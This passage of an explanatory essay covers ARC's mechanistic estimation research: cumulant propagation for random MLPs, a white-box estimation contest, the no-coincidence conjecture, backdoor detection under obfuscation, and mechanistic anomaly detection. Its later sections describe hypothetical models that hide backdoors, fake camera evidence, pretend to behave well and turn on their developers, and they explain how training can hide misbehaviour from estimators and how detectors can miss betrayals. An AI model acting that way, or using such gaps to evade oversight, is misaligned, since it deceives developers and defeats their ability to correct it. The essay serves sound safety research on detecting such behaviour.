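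Mechanistic estimates depend less on luck in wide networks, because the sum of many roughly independent contributions is closer to Gaussian when none of them dominates. If we added 100 units like $h_1$ instead of two and moved the cut-off to match, the two large corrections would each be about 50 times smaller relative to the spread of the total.

### Wide networks with random weights

In May 2026, ARC applied this idea to MLPs with many neurons in each layer. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) draws every weight independently from a Gaussian and the inputs from a standard normal distribution. It then estimates each particular network's average output over these inputs without running the network.

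Their method, *cumulant propagation*, tracks joint cumulants up to some order $K$. Multiplying by a weight matrix is the easy step, because covariances, for example, follow a simple rule:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(z_i, z_j) = \sum_{a,b} W_{ia} W_{jb}\, \mathrm{Cov}(h_a, h_b)$$

Higher cumulants follow the same pattern with more copies of $W$. At each ReLU, the program uses a series and keeps only the leading terms. For two different neurons, the series contains powers of their covariance, which is typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$ in a network of width $n$. At width 256 that is 1/16, so successive terms shrink quickly. But a neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which doesn't shrink as the network gets wider. The researchers had to handle such cases separately and make one other correction. Without these two changes, the error stopped falling as width increased.

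At width 256, a full table of third cumulants has 256³ entries, or nearly 17 million (many of them duplicates), far too many for a person to read.

Wu and colleagues proved that their fastest version needs less computation than sampling when the network is wide enough. For a mean squared error of about $\varepsilon^2$, the costs grow as follows:

$$\text{sampling: } \frac{n^2}{\varepsilon^2} \qquad\qquad \text{cumulant propagation: } \frac{n}{\varepsilon^2}$$

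Sampling is thus slower by a factor of $n$, ignoring constants that may be large. The theorem holds on average over random weights, for a fixed number of layers and a target $\varepsilon^2$ no larger than about $1/n^2$. The proof covers polynomial activation functions but not ReLU, which the experiments used.

The experiments used networks with widths from 4 to 256 and 2 to 12 hidden layers. The researchers ran each network on about 17 billion random inputs to get reference values. At width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and about 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, they did worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants. Sampling that spreads its inputs more evenly beat ordinary sampling by at most a factor of about 10.

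These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In running time, cumulant propagation is often slower than sampling. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* attributes this to code that nobody has seriously optimised. That explanation seems plausible, since matrix multiplication accounts for most of the operations in both methods, but nobody has yet demonstrated the speed-up in running time.

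The advantage is larger for rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether its input exceeds 3, so the average output became a small probability. With the compute needed for 5,695 samples, sampling is worse than always guessing zero when the probability is below about one in 5,700. Cumulant propagation had a relative error under 30% at probabilities 100 times smaller, around two in a million. It outperformed every alternative they tried until the probability was nearly 10,000 times smaller.

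The estimates also have gradients, so developers could train a network to reduce them. The researchers trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16 without running either on sample inputs. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the estimates become less reliable once the weights stop being random. ARC hopes such training would discourage dangerous behaviour too rare to appear in any training sample. The experiment shows only that the estimates can guide training in an imitation task with two tiny networks.

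### Depth, width and a failed conjecture

Depth causes trouble because each layer works from the approximation made at the layer before. Wu and colleagues conjecture that, with $L$ hidden layers, the mean squared error relative to the output's variance is at most

$$c_K \left(\frac{L}{n}\right)^K$$

where $c_K$ depends only on $K$. At width 256 and $K = 3$, going from 4 layers to 32 would raise this limit by a factor of 512. A wider network could make up for the extra depth, but nobody knows how to match sampling if the number of layers keeps growing with the width.

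Narrow networks are also an open problem. At a fixed width, tracking more cumulants may not keep reducing the error. In the experiments, raising $K$ sometimes made estimates worse at small widths, much as adding the fourth cumulant did in the two-unit example.

ARC had hoped to prove that mechanistic estimates can do slightly better than sampling in the long run, rather than only match it. With $N$ runs, sampling has a squared error proportional to $1/N$. Adding up the errors for budgets of one run, two runs, three runs and so on gives an infinite total, because $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \ldots$ grows without limit. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always has a finite total. That would have given AI systems a precise target to search for, in place of the informal word "mechanistic".

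In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) reported on 4 December that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample, which they checked in Lean. The counterexample disproves a version of the conjecture that limits how often an estimator can consult the system. Extending the disproof to a version that limits computing time may require a standard kind of cryptographic assumption. Several estimators for random problems do achieve a finite total squared error, but so do some sampling methods that aren't mechanistic, so the target was imperfect regardless of the counterexample.

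The counterexample doesn't contradict the matching sampling principle, which doesn't require an advantage in every case. Hilton and colleagues say the result only slightly lowers their confidence in ARC's wider plans. But they now consider spending about a person-year on the work a strategic mistake.

### Why training makes estimation harder

In a random network, patterns that involve many neurons at once are usually weak, so an estimator can ignore them, but training can make one of these patterns important.

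Suppose three neurons each output +1 or −1, and training has made their product always +1. This leaves four possible combinations, which we assume are equally likely. Each neuron averages zero and every pair is uncorrelated, so an estimator that uses only means and covariances would put the chance of three +1s at 1/8. The true chance is 1/4, because +1, +1, +1 is one of the four combinations.

The same trick works with ten neurons, but only a tenth-order cumulant reveals the pattern. A layer of 256 neurons has about $3 \times 10^{17}$ groups of ten, far too many to check, so the explanation would have to identify which group the estimator should track. ARC wants to build such explanations during training and update them whenever the weights change. It compares random networks to the base case of a proof by induction, and compares updating the explanations to the inductive step, which is much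 harder.

One reason to track a network's weights during training is that their structure might be too hard to find afterwards. An ARC researcher notes that most cryptographers think a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly learn more from its code than from running it. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, studying them after training would reveal no more than running the network, but a program that had tracked them during training might still be able to identify what they do.

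ARC has tried the problem on a network with one very wide hidden layer, where the first layer of weights is random and only the second is trained. According to ARC's November 2025 account, ordinary cumulant propagation shouldn't work even here, because the low-order cumulants may not be the most important ones. ARC instead approximates the network, up to its last activation function, by a polynomial in the inputs. The explanation stores the polynomial's coefficients, and the estimator uses them to calculate cumulants by summing an infinite series. If the hidden layer is vastly wider than the input, there is time to approximate the sum by brute force. At the time of the account, ARC had made progress on a faster method for layers that are merely large, but hadn't finished it.

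ARC's estimate for the transformer that outputs the largest number shows that good estimates for a trained network are possible. But researchers designed that estimator around a mechanism they already understood, and ARC ultimately needs a program that finds the structure on its own.

The tiny models in ARC's *AlgZoo* would be a natural next test. Even the largest is nearly 90,000 times smaller than GPT-2 small, and running one takes so little compute that researchers can easily check an estimate of its average behaviour. But the models are too narrow for the theorem about wide networks to help, and some are recurrent. ARC expects recurrent networks to be much harder than MLPs even when their weights are random, because reusing the same weights at every step can alone create structure.

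### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited other people to improve its methods. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* says that these methods "break down as the depth grows" and that ARC is very confident that they can be improved significantly. Contestants write a program that receives the weights of a random MLP and estimates the average output of each neuron in the last layer. They may use any method, including sampling, and ARC encourages them to use language models.

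AIcrowd, the platform that runs the contest with ARC, scores each network by

$$\text{mean squared error} \times \max\left(0.5,\ \frac{\text{computation used}}{\text{computation allowed}}\right)$$

Lower scores are better. The second factor rewards programs that use less computation, but only down to half the budget. A program that exceeds the budget is scored as if it had answered zero every time.

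The rounds used different networks, as AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) and AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) set out:

| Round | Width | Layers | Operations allowed per network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | $6.8 \times 10^{10}$ |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | $2.72 \times 10^{11}$ |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | $2.2 \times 10^{12}$ |

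At two operations per weight, each budget is enough to run the network about 65,000 times. Phase 1 was the hardest round for cumulant propagation because its networks were deep for their width. In Phase 2, the ratio of depth to width fell to 1/64, the same as in the four-layer networks on which ARC had already beaten sampling.

*A technique census of Phase 1*, a contestant's review, reports that a final rescore of the public results removed two leading entries whose errors were smaller than any published technique could explain. The other scores barely changed. Prizes depend on a separate run on networks that contestants haven't seen, and the organisers hadn't announced those results when the review appeared.

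One Phase 2 entry combined the two approaches. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) describes a program that takes 75% of its answer from a form of covariance propagation and 25% from a refined kind of sampling. On 100 public test networks, it scored about $3.0 \times 10^{-7}$, roughly 25% better than its baseline, and used 9% of the budget.

A blend can win because the two methods make different errors. Suppose sampling has three times the squared error of propagation, and the errors are unrelated. If propagation's squared error is 1, the blend's is

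$$0.75^2 \times 1 + 0.25^2 \times 3 = 0.75$$

which is a quarter lower than propagation alone. For someone who only wants an accurate answer, this is a good reason to combine them. ARC expects the best possible methods to avoid sampling entirely, and this entry is some evidence that the methods people have now don't. Phase 2 submissions closed on 17 October.

### From random networks to language models

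Even a method with a perfect score in the contest would be far from handling a language model. The contest's networks have random weights, no attention heads and Gaussian inputs, whereas a language model has trained weights and takes text as input, and its behaviour may depend on thousands of tokens it has generated. Hilton acknowledges that ARC's approach would also have to cover cases where a model runs a Python program and uses the result, and agrees that this sounds "scarily ambitious".

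Wu and Hilton point out that a catastrophe such as "the model writes buggy code" can be defined precisely by asking a second language model to judge the output. A mechanistic estimate would then have to account for the judge as well as the model.

Real inputs are also a problem, because nobody has a formula for what people will ask a chatbot. ARC proposes learning the input distribution from samples, which its rule for mechanistic estimators allows, and then analysing the network mechanistically on that distribution.

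In a simple case, a network responds only to inputs above 3, and each input is a single number drawn from a bell curve with variance 1 and an unknown mean. We want to estimate how often the network responds, using 1,000 sample inputs. If the true mean is 0, the answer is 0.135%. Running the network on all 1,000 inputs would give one or two responses on average, with a typical error of about 86% of the right answer. If we instead use the inputs to estimate the mean and then calculate the area of the bell curve above 3, the typical error is about 10%.

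The improvement comes from knowing that the inputs follow a bell curve. If large values are more common than in a bell curve, the calculation could be far too low, and 1,000 ordinary inputs might show little sign of the error. Parulekar and Liu had a similar problem with the activations of small language models. Their method worked much better when they assumed that extreme values were more common than in a bell curve, but it still produced some severe underestimates where the assumed distribution had the wrong tails.

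For text, ARC suggests starting from a broad family of possible distributions, perhaps those a generative model could produce, and using real examples to narrow it down. As of June 2026, ARC had spent very little time on the details.

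## Can an explanation nobody can read be trusted?

People can trust a formal proof that they can't follow if a program has checked every step. Checking the steps isn't enough for a heuristic explanation of a network, because the explanation can leave something out and reach a wrong conclusion even if all its arithmetic is correct. It might also be impossible to find the structure that matters in the finished weights. And the process that produces the explanation, or the training that uses it, may end up rewarding numbers for being reassuring rather than accurate.

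### Explanations that leave something out

Some of the missing structure may not be in the network. Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, imagines a model that behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind all at once. Suppose each property turns up twice in 10,000 sample prompts. If the properties are independent, all three occur together about once in 125 billion prompts. But if one unkind prompt in ten is also untrue, and one in ten of those is also unnecessary, all three occur together once in 500,000 prompts. ARC holds that an explanation needs to capture such a correlation only if the model's own weights reflect it. Capturing only those correlations may be enough to catch a model that is planning something, but it is less useful for predicting how often a model will misbehave by accident.

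For structure inside the network, trust depends on how thoroughly someone has searched, and nobody can show that a search was complete. ARC bases its hope on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that anything in mathematics that looks like an outrageous coincidence has a reason. For example, prime numbers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than those that leave 1. Mathematicians have a heuristic explanation for this apparent coincidence.

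### The no-coincidence conjecture

The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns Gowers's idea into a precise conjecture about logic circuits. Each circuit takes $3n$ bits, returns $3n$ bits, and is reversible, meaning no two inputs give the same output. The coincidence is that no input ending in $n$ zeros gives an output ending in $n$ zeros.

There are $2^{2n}$ inputs that end in $n$ zeros. If the circuit scrambled its inputs at random, each of them would have a chance of $2^{-n}$ of giving an output that ends the same way. The chance that none does is therefore about

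$$(1 - 2^{-n})^{2^{2n}} \approx e^{-2^n}$$

With $n = 10$, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and we would expect about a thousand of them to give such an output. The chance that none does is roughly one in $10^{445}$.

Some circuits have this property for an obvious reason. If a circuit flips every bit, an input that ends in zeros gives an output that ends in ones. The conjecture is that every circuit with the property has a reason that someone could write down for a program to check. More exactly, there is a checking program $V$ that receives a circuit $C$ and an explanation $\pi$, such that:

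- for every $C$ with the property, some $\pi$ makes $V$ accept;
- for 99% of random circuits, no $\pi$ makes $V$ accept.

The length of $\pi$ and the running time of $V$ may grow no faster than a fixed power of the circuit's size, so $V$ can't try every input. Trying a few at random wouldn't help either, because with $n = 100$ even an ordinary circuit gives such an output only about once in $10^{30}$ tries.

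A circuit that $V$ accepts may still lack the property. Take a circuit that leaves its first $n$ bits alone and scrambles the other $2n$ without any pattern. Only the middle $n$ bits make a difference, so there are $2^n$ cases to consider, each with a $2^{-n}$ chance of giving an output that ends in $n$ zeros. The chance that none of them does is about $1/e$, or 37%. Nothing distinguishes the circuits that have the property from those that don't, so ARC expects $V$ to accept them all, although about 63% of them lack it. An accepted explanation shows only that the property would no longer be astonishing. Someone deciding whether to release a model would need to know that this is a much weaker assurance than a proof.

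ARC deliberately weakened the requirement. If $V$ had to reject 100% of random circuits instead of 99%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists doubt. Roughly, NP = coNP would mean that whenever a puzzle has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none.

### What an answer would tell us

Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, say that the conjecture, if true, would be evidence that rare behaviour leaves structure people can detect. If it is false, that would be evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common and that we should expect them inside AI models. In that case, ARC says it might lose confidence that networks have the kind of explanations it wants, and change direction.

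Even if the conjecture is true, we may not be able to find the explanations it guarantees. It is about random circuits, whereas trained networks are far from random. The checker might also accept explanations that have nothing to do with structure. ARC thinks the conjecture is more likely to be true for an unsatisfying reason than false for an unsatisfying reason, so a disproof would probably teach us more than a proof.

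We may get neither a proof nor a disproof of the conjecture. If it is true, ARC thinks it probably can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out a circuit that has the property by luck. A disproof would also prove that P ≠ NP, so it is unlikely to be easy. ARC thinks it is realistic to find a checker that seems to work, even if nobody can prove that it always does.

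*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, with one extra assumption, the conjecture implies a stronger version of itself. In that version, the 99% can rise almost to the share of circuits that lack the property, though the computation needed for checking may also rise steeply. The stronger version is harder to believe, which counts somewhat against the original. The post's author leans towards thinking the conjecture is false.

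Dunbar and Aaronson wanted a version about neural networks. A coincidence is surprising only if the network's outputs on different inputs are nearly independent, so they worked out when this is true of very wide networks with random weights. If two inputs have uncorrelated signals at one layer, the correlation at the next is

$$\frac{\left(\mathbb{E}[\sigma(z)]\right)^2}{\mathbb{E}[\sigma(z)^2]}$$

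where $\sigma$ is the activation function and $z$ follows a standard bell curve. For ReLU this is 0.32. After another layer the correlation is 0.49, then 0.60, and it keeps rising towards 1. A deep random ReLU network therefore gives similar outputs for very different inputs, and an apparent coincidence may mean little. The activation function tanh averages zero, so uncorrelated signals stay uncorrelated and correlated ones drift apart.

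Dunbar and Aaronson's conjecture concerns tanh networks with $n$ inputs and $n$ outputs. The coincidence is that none of the $2^n$ inputs made up of +1s and −1s makes every output negative. As written, this isn't rare enough. Each input has a $2^{-n}$ chance of making every output negative, so a random network has one such input on average. If the outputs were independent, about 37% of random networks would have none, and a checker that must accept all of those couldn't reject 99% of random networks. The problem looks easy to repair, for instance by requiring only half the outputs to be negative. Dunbar and Aaronson say they are agnostic about whether the conjecture is true.

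### Structure hidden in the finished weights

Even if every surprising behaviour has an explanation, we might not be able to find it in the weights. Most cryptographers believe that a kind of program scrambling called *indistinguishability obfuscation* is possible. Suppose one program adds up the numbers from 1 to $k$ one at a time, and another computes $k(k+1)/2$. They always give the same answer, but by different mechanisms. If we pad them to the same length and scramble them this way, they still work, but nobody with a feasible amount of computing power can tell which is which.

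Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, used this idea to study backdoors. They describe a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker chooses a function $f$ that answers 0 or 1, and a distribution of inputs.
2. A random draw from that distribution picks the trigger, $x^*$.
3. The attacker writes a backdoored function $f^*$, which must differ from $f$ on the trigger but on no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
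4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to say which.

The defender sees the complete code. The trigger is random because an attacker who could choose it could too easily insert an undetectable backdoor.

With unlimited computing power, the defender can usually win if the backdoor is rare enough. The defender uses the function's answers on other inputs to predict its answer on the input in question, then compares the prediction with the actual answer. How rare the backdoor must be depends on how flexible the functions are. The usual measure of flexibility is the *VC dimension* $d$, the largest number of inputs on which the functions can produce every possible combination of answers. With $m$ examples, the prediction is wrong at most about $d/m$ of the time, and the chance that the examples include an altered answer is at most $m\varepsilon$.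 If $d$ is 100, $\varepsilon$ is one in a million and $m$ is 10,000, both limits are 1%. Repeating the prediction with fresh examples and taking a majority vote makes it more reliable.

Christiano and colleagues proved, under certain cryptographic assumptions, that no defence using realistic computing power works for logic circuits in general. The attacker starts from a function whose answers look random, so the defender can't predict the right answer. Obfuscation then hides where the attacker changed the code.

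The result for decision trees is more encouraging. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. When all inputs are equally likely, a backdoor that affects very few of them must lie at the end of an unusually long series, so the defender can detect it in the time it takes to run the tree once. Learning the tree from examples would take longer. This defence uses the tree's structure, and it works even if the tree is far too large for anyone to read.

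The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* compares the backdoored function to a model that behaves well in training so that it can behave uncooperatively later. ARC acknowledges that the analogy is imperfect. The theorem assumes an attacker who scrambles the code on purpose, and nobody has shown that gradient descent does anything similar. But the theorem does rule out an efficient method that works on every network, so a guarantee would have to use some knowledge of how the network was produced.

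### Watching the network learn

This is why ARC wants to build the explanation during training, with a second process that records new structure as it appears. In June 2026 an ARC researcher gave the example of a model that learns that certain chemicals improve refrigerators but damage the ozone layer. The explanation would incorporate that fact as the model learned it. If the model later had a harmful plan that relied on the fact, the estimated risk of catastrophe should reflect that plan, even if no person knew the chemistry.

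Some people have asked whether this amounts to training a second model that is honest by design. The researcher calls that "very loosely correct". For a network with a trillion parameters, ARC hopes for an explanation of about the same size. If keeping the explanation up to date took as much computing as training the network, the total computing would double, much as it would if a second model were trained. That would be expensive, but far less so than a method whose computing needs grew exponentially.

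Only someone who watches from the beginning can use this remedy. It wouldn't help with models that already exist, or with weights that a company downloads from a developer who kept no record. A buyer would also need assurance that the record matches the weights being sold, because someone could have altered the weights after the record was made.

### What an explanation may take for granted

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and came to doubt that its plan could work. ARC recommends his criticisms to readers in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*. In *David Matolcsi's Shortform* he says that either the research direction is unsound or he still misunderstands the basics after 15 months.

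Matolcsi's greatest concern is what he calls empirical regularities. GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of a fact about the world, and nothing inside the network explains that fact, so an explanation has to take it as given. But if an explanation may also take as given that the model behaves nicely whenever someone asks it to, the explanation offers no protection against a model that is only pretending. Matolcsi couldn't see how to decide which regularities an explanation should be allowed to take as given.

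An explanation can also go too far by connecting facts that the model does not connect. For example, a model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without having learned that gravity accounts for both. A search rewarded for better explanations could use up its compute rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach anything related to deception.

An ARC researcher answered in 2026, in the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, that the plan had changed and ARC now thinks everything in a purely computational system should have an explanation. For instance, an estimator should be able to work out how much losing its queen lowers a chess program's chance of winning, more accurately than by playing out a set of games. Only facts about the data may go unexplained, and ARC prefers the simplest ones. A method with that preference could accept "Obama follows Barack"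 without explanation, but it should avoid accepting "This model always behaves nicely when asked", because that fact is about as complicated as the model itself.

ARC also wants a single explanation $\pi$ of the whole model, and no longer expects to choose which questions an explanation should answer. A family of estimators $G_m(X \mid \pi)$ would accompany it, where $X$ is the quantity to estimate and $m$ is the computing budget. The explanation would leave out unimportant details, which the estimator would account for by computing for longer.

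This reply is better than ARC's 2025 answer because it makes failure easier to recognise. If ARC can't explain a network that works entirely inside a computer, it can't attribute the failure to the outside world. But the reply describes what ARC hopes to build, and nobody yet has such an explanation for a trained network of any size. The reply also shifts part of the problem to whoever decides which facts about the data to model.

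Matolcsi raises a related difficulty with explanations that cite goals. People explain why a shop has food on its shelves by saying that competent staff have the job of putting it there. They might similarly explain the behavior of an AI system guarding a diamond by saying that it wants the cameras to show the diamond and is good at its job. That explanation would be equally true of a system that protects the diamond and one that fakes the pictures.

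### Training against the estimate

ARC wants to use its estimates to train models as well as to assess them. This creates a new risk, because training favors any change to the model that lowers the estimate.

Suppose a model misbehaves when three neurons are active together. Each is active on 10% of inputs, independently of the others, so the estimator, which assumes independence, correctly puts the rate of misbehaviour at 0.1%. Training then reduces each neuron's activity to 5% of inputs, and the estimate falls by a factor of eight, to 0.0125%. But if training has also made the neurons active on the same inputs, the real rate has risen by a factor of 50, to 5%.

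Training can hide misbehaviour from the estimator without anyone intending it. If the misbehaviour raises the model's score on its task, hiding it lowers that score less than removing it would. To prevent this, the explanation would have to record the new connection between the neurons as soon as it formed. An estimate can therefore be unreliable for a network that has been trained against it, even if it is reliable for other networks.

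An accurate estimate can also be useless for training. ARC's imagined model misbehaves only when it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048. Before anyone knows the factors, developers can at best train on inputs containing random numbers of the right size. The chance that one of these is a factor is less than one in $10^{300}$. Even if the estimator calculated this probability exactly, the signal would be lost among ordinary errors, and training would not remove the model's plan to misbehave. According to Matolcsi, ARC accepts this and expects to need more sophisticated methods, but had no proposed solution when he wrote.

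### Checks that need no reader

People can test an unreadable explanation without understanding it, in several ways.

**The program that searches for an explanation shouldn't also score it.** Developers can keep one estimator out of training altogether. In the example with three neurons, a second estimator that tracked which neurons are active together would have revealed the problem. But if both estimators leave out the same kind of structure, their scores will match and both will be wrong.

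One check is to withhold the questions used to test an explanation. ARC's matching sampling principle already includes this check, because it draws the context at random. But random questions will rarely involve a rare danger.

Researchers can test a method by planting faults in a network. For example, they can add a backdoor whose trigger appears with a known frequency, then check whether the estimated failure rate rises by the right amount. If a method finds all 20 planted faults, it could still be missing up to about 14% of similar faults, at the usual 95% confidence level. This limit doesn't apply to faults that arise in other ways.

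One way to check an explanation is to run the search again. Circuit searches often produce different explanations on different runs, but this matters less if those explanations lead to the same answers to new questions. Comparing the answers can't reveal an error that every run makes.

MechEvalAgent, an AI system that evaluates interpretability research, combines checks of this kind. It checks coherence (whether the conclusions follow from the experiments), reproducibility (whether repeating the experiments gives the same results) and generalisability (whether the findings hold beyond the cases that produced them). The last two checks would work just as well on an explanation that nobody can read. Coherence is harder to check because a list of a million correlations contains no argument. AI systems that explain or check research can also be confidently wrong, so their conclusions need to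 be tested against known answers.

### Whether an output arose for the usual reason

Most of these checks concern a model's behaviour in general, but *mechanistic anomaly detection* is meant to judge one output at a time. In ARC's example of the diamond in the vault, developers would collect many cases where they are sure nobody tampered with the cameras. They would then build an explanation of why the model's actions lead the cameras to show the diamond. A program would compare the model's activations on each new case with that explanation. If the cameras were going to show the diamond for some other reason, the program would raise an alarm, and no person would need to know the reason.

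In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tried a simpler version of this. They trained detectors to flag cases in which a model's internal features differed substantially from those in the training environment, using many kinds of feature and many ways of scoring the difference. Some detectors separated normal from anomalous cases very well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. The researchers think such detectors may be useful when little is at stake, but that high-stakes use will probably require better detectors and better tests. Because the detectors looked for unusual activations without comparing them to an explanation, the results provide little evidence about whether ARC's full idea would work.

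A deeper problem is defining "the usual reason". Matolcsi (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, imagines a thief who attacks the vault with a swarm of tiny robots, which the AI system defeats with a swarm of its own. The diamond is safe, but nothing similar happened in the original cases, so a detector strict enough to catch every kind of tampering might raise a false alarm. Matolcsi suspects that even an unfamiliar drill could set one off, while others at ARC expect false alarms only in more outlandish cases.

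A looser definition could miss real betrayals. If a model has always behaved well to gain power, and then turns on its developers to gain power, it has acted for its usual reason both times.

ARC has considered an easier case, in which a slow model that people trust can do the same task as a fast one they don't. An anomaly is then clearly defined as any case in which the fast model's answer differs from the one the slow model would give. But the detector still has to detect the difference without running the slow model, and Matolcsi thinks it may lack the information to do so. For example, a strong chess program often picks the same move as an exhaustive search of every possible game, but its activations may contain nothing that corresponds to the steps of that search.

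Another proposal uses the fact that incomplete tampering tends to make the cameras contradict each other. If we remove half the actions of an honest guard, the thief may get the diamond, but all the cameras will show that it is gone. If we remove half the actions of a system that is faking the pictures, one camera may show the diamond while another shows an empty vault. A program could therefore predict what the cameras would show with various actions removed, and look for contradictions. This fails when a thief is also attacking the cameras, because an honest guard who protects only half of them leaves the same kind of contradiction. ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution.

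In June 2026 the ARC researcher wrote that nobody had managed to turn mechanistic anomaly detection into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, let alone provide serious evidence for one. The researcher couldn't say how it would work and didn't think anyone else at ARC could either, though many colleagues remained optimistic. The work is mostly on hold while ARC first tries to explain why models perform well. Outside ARC, *MAD Agenda* aims to propose concrete conjectures whose proof or refutation would count as progress.
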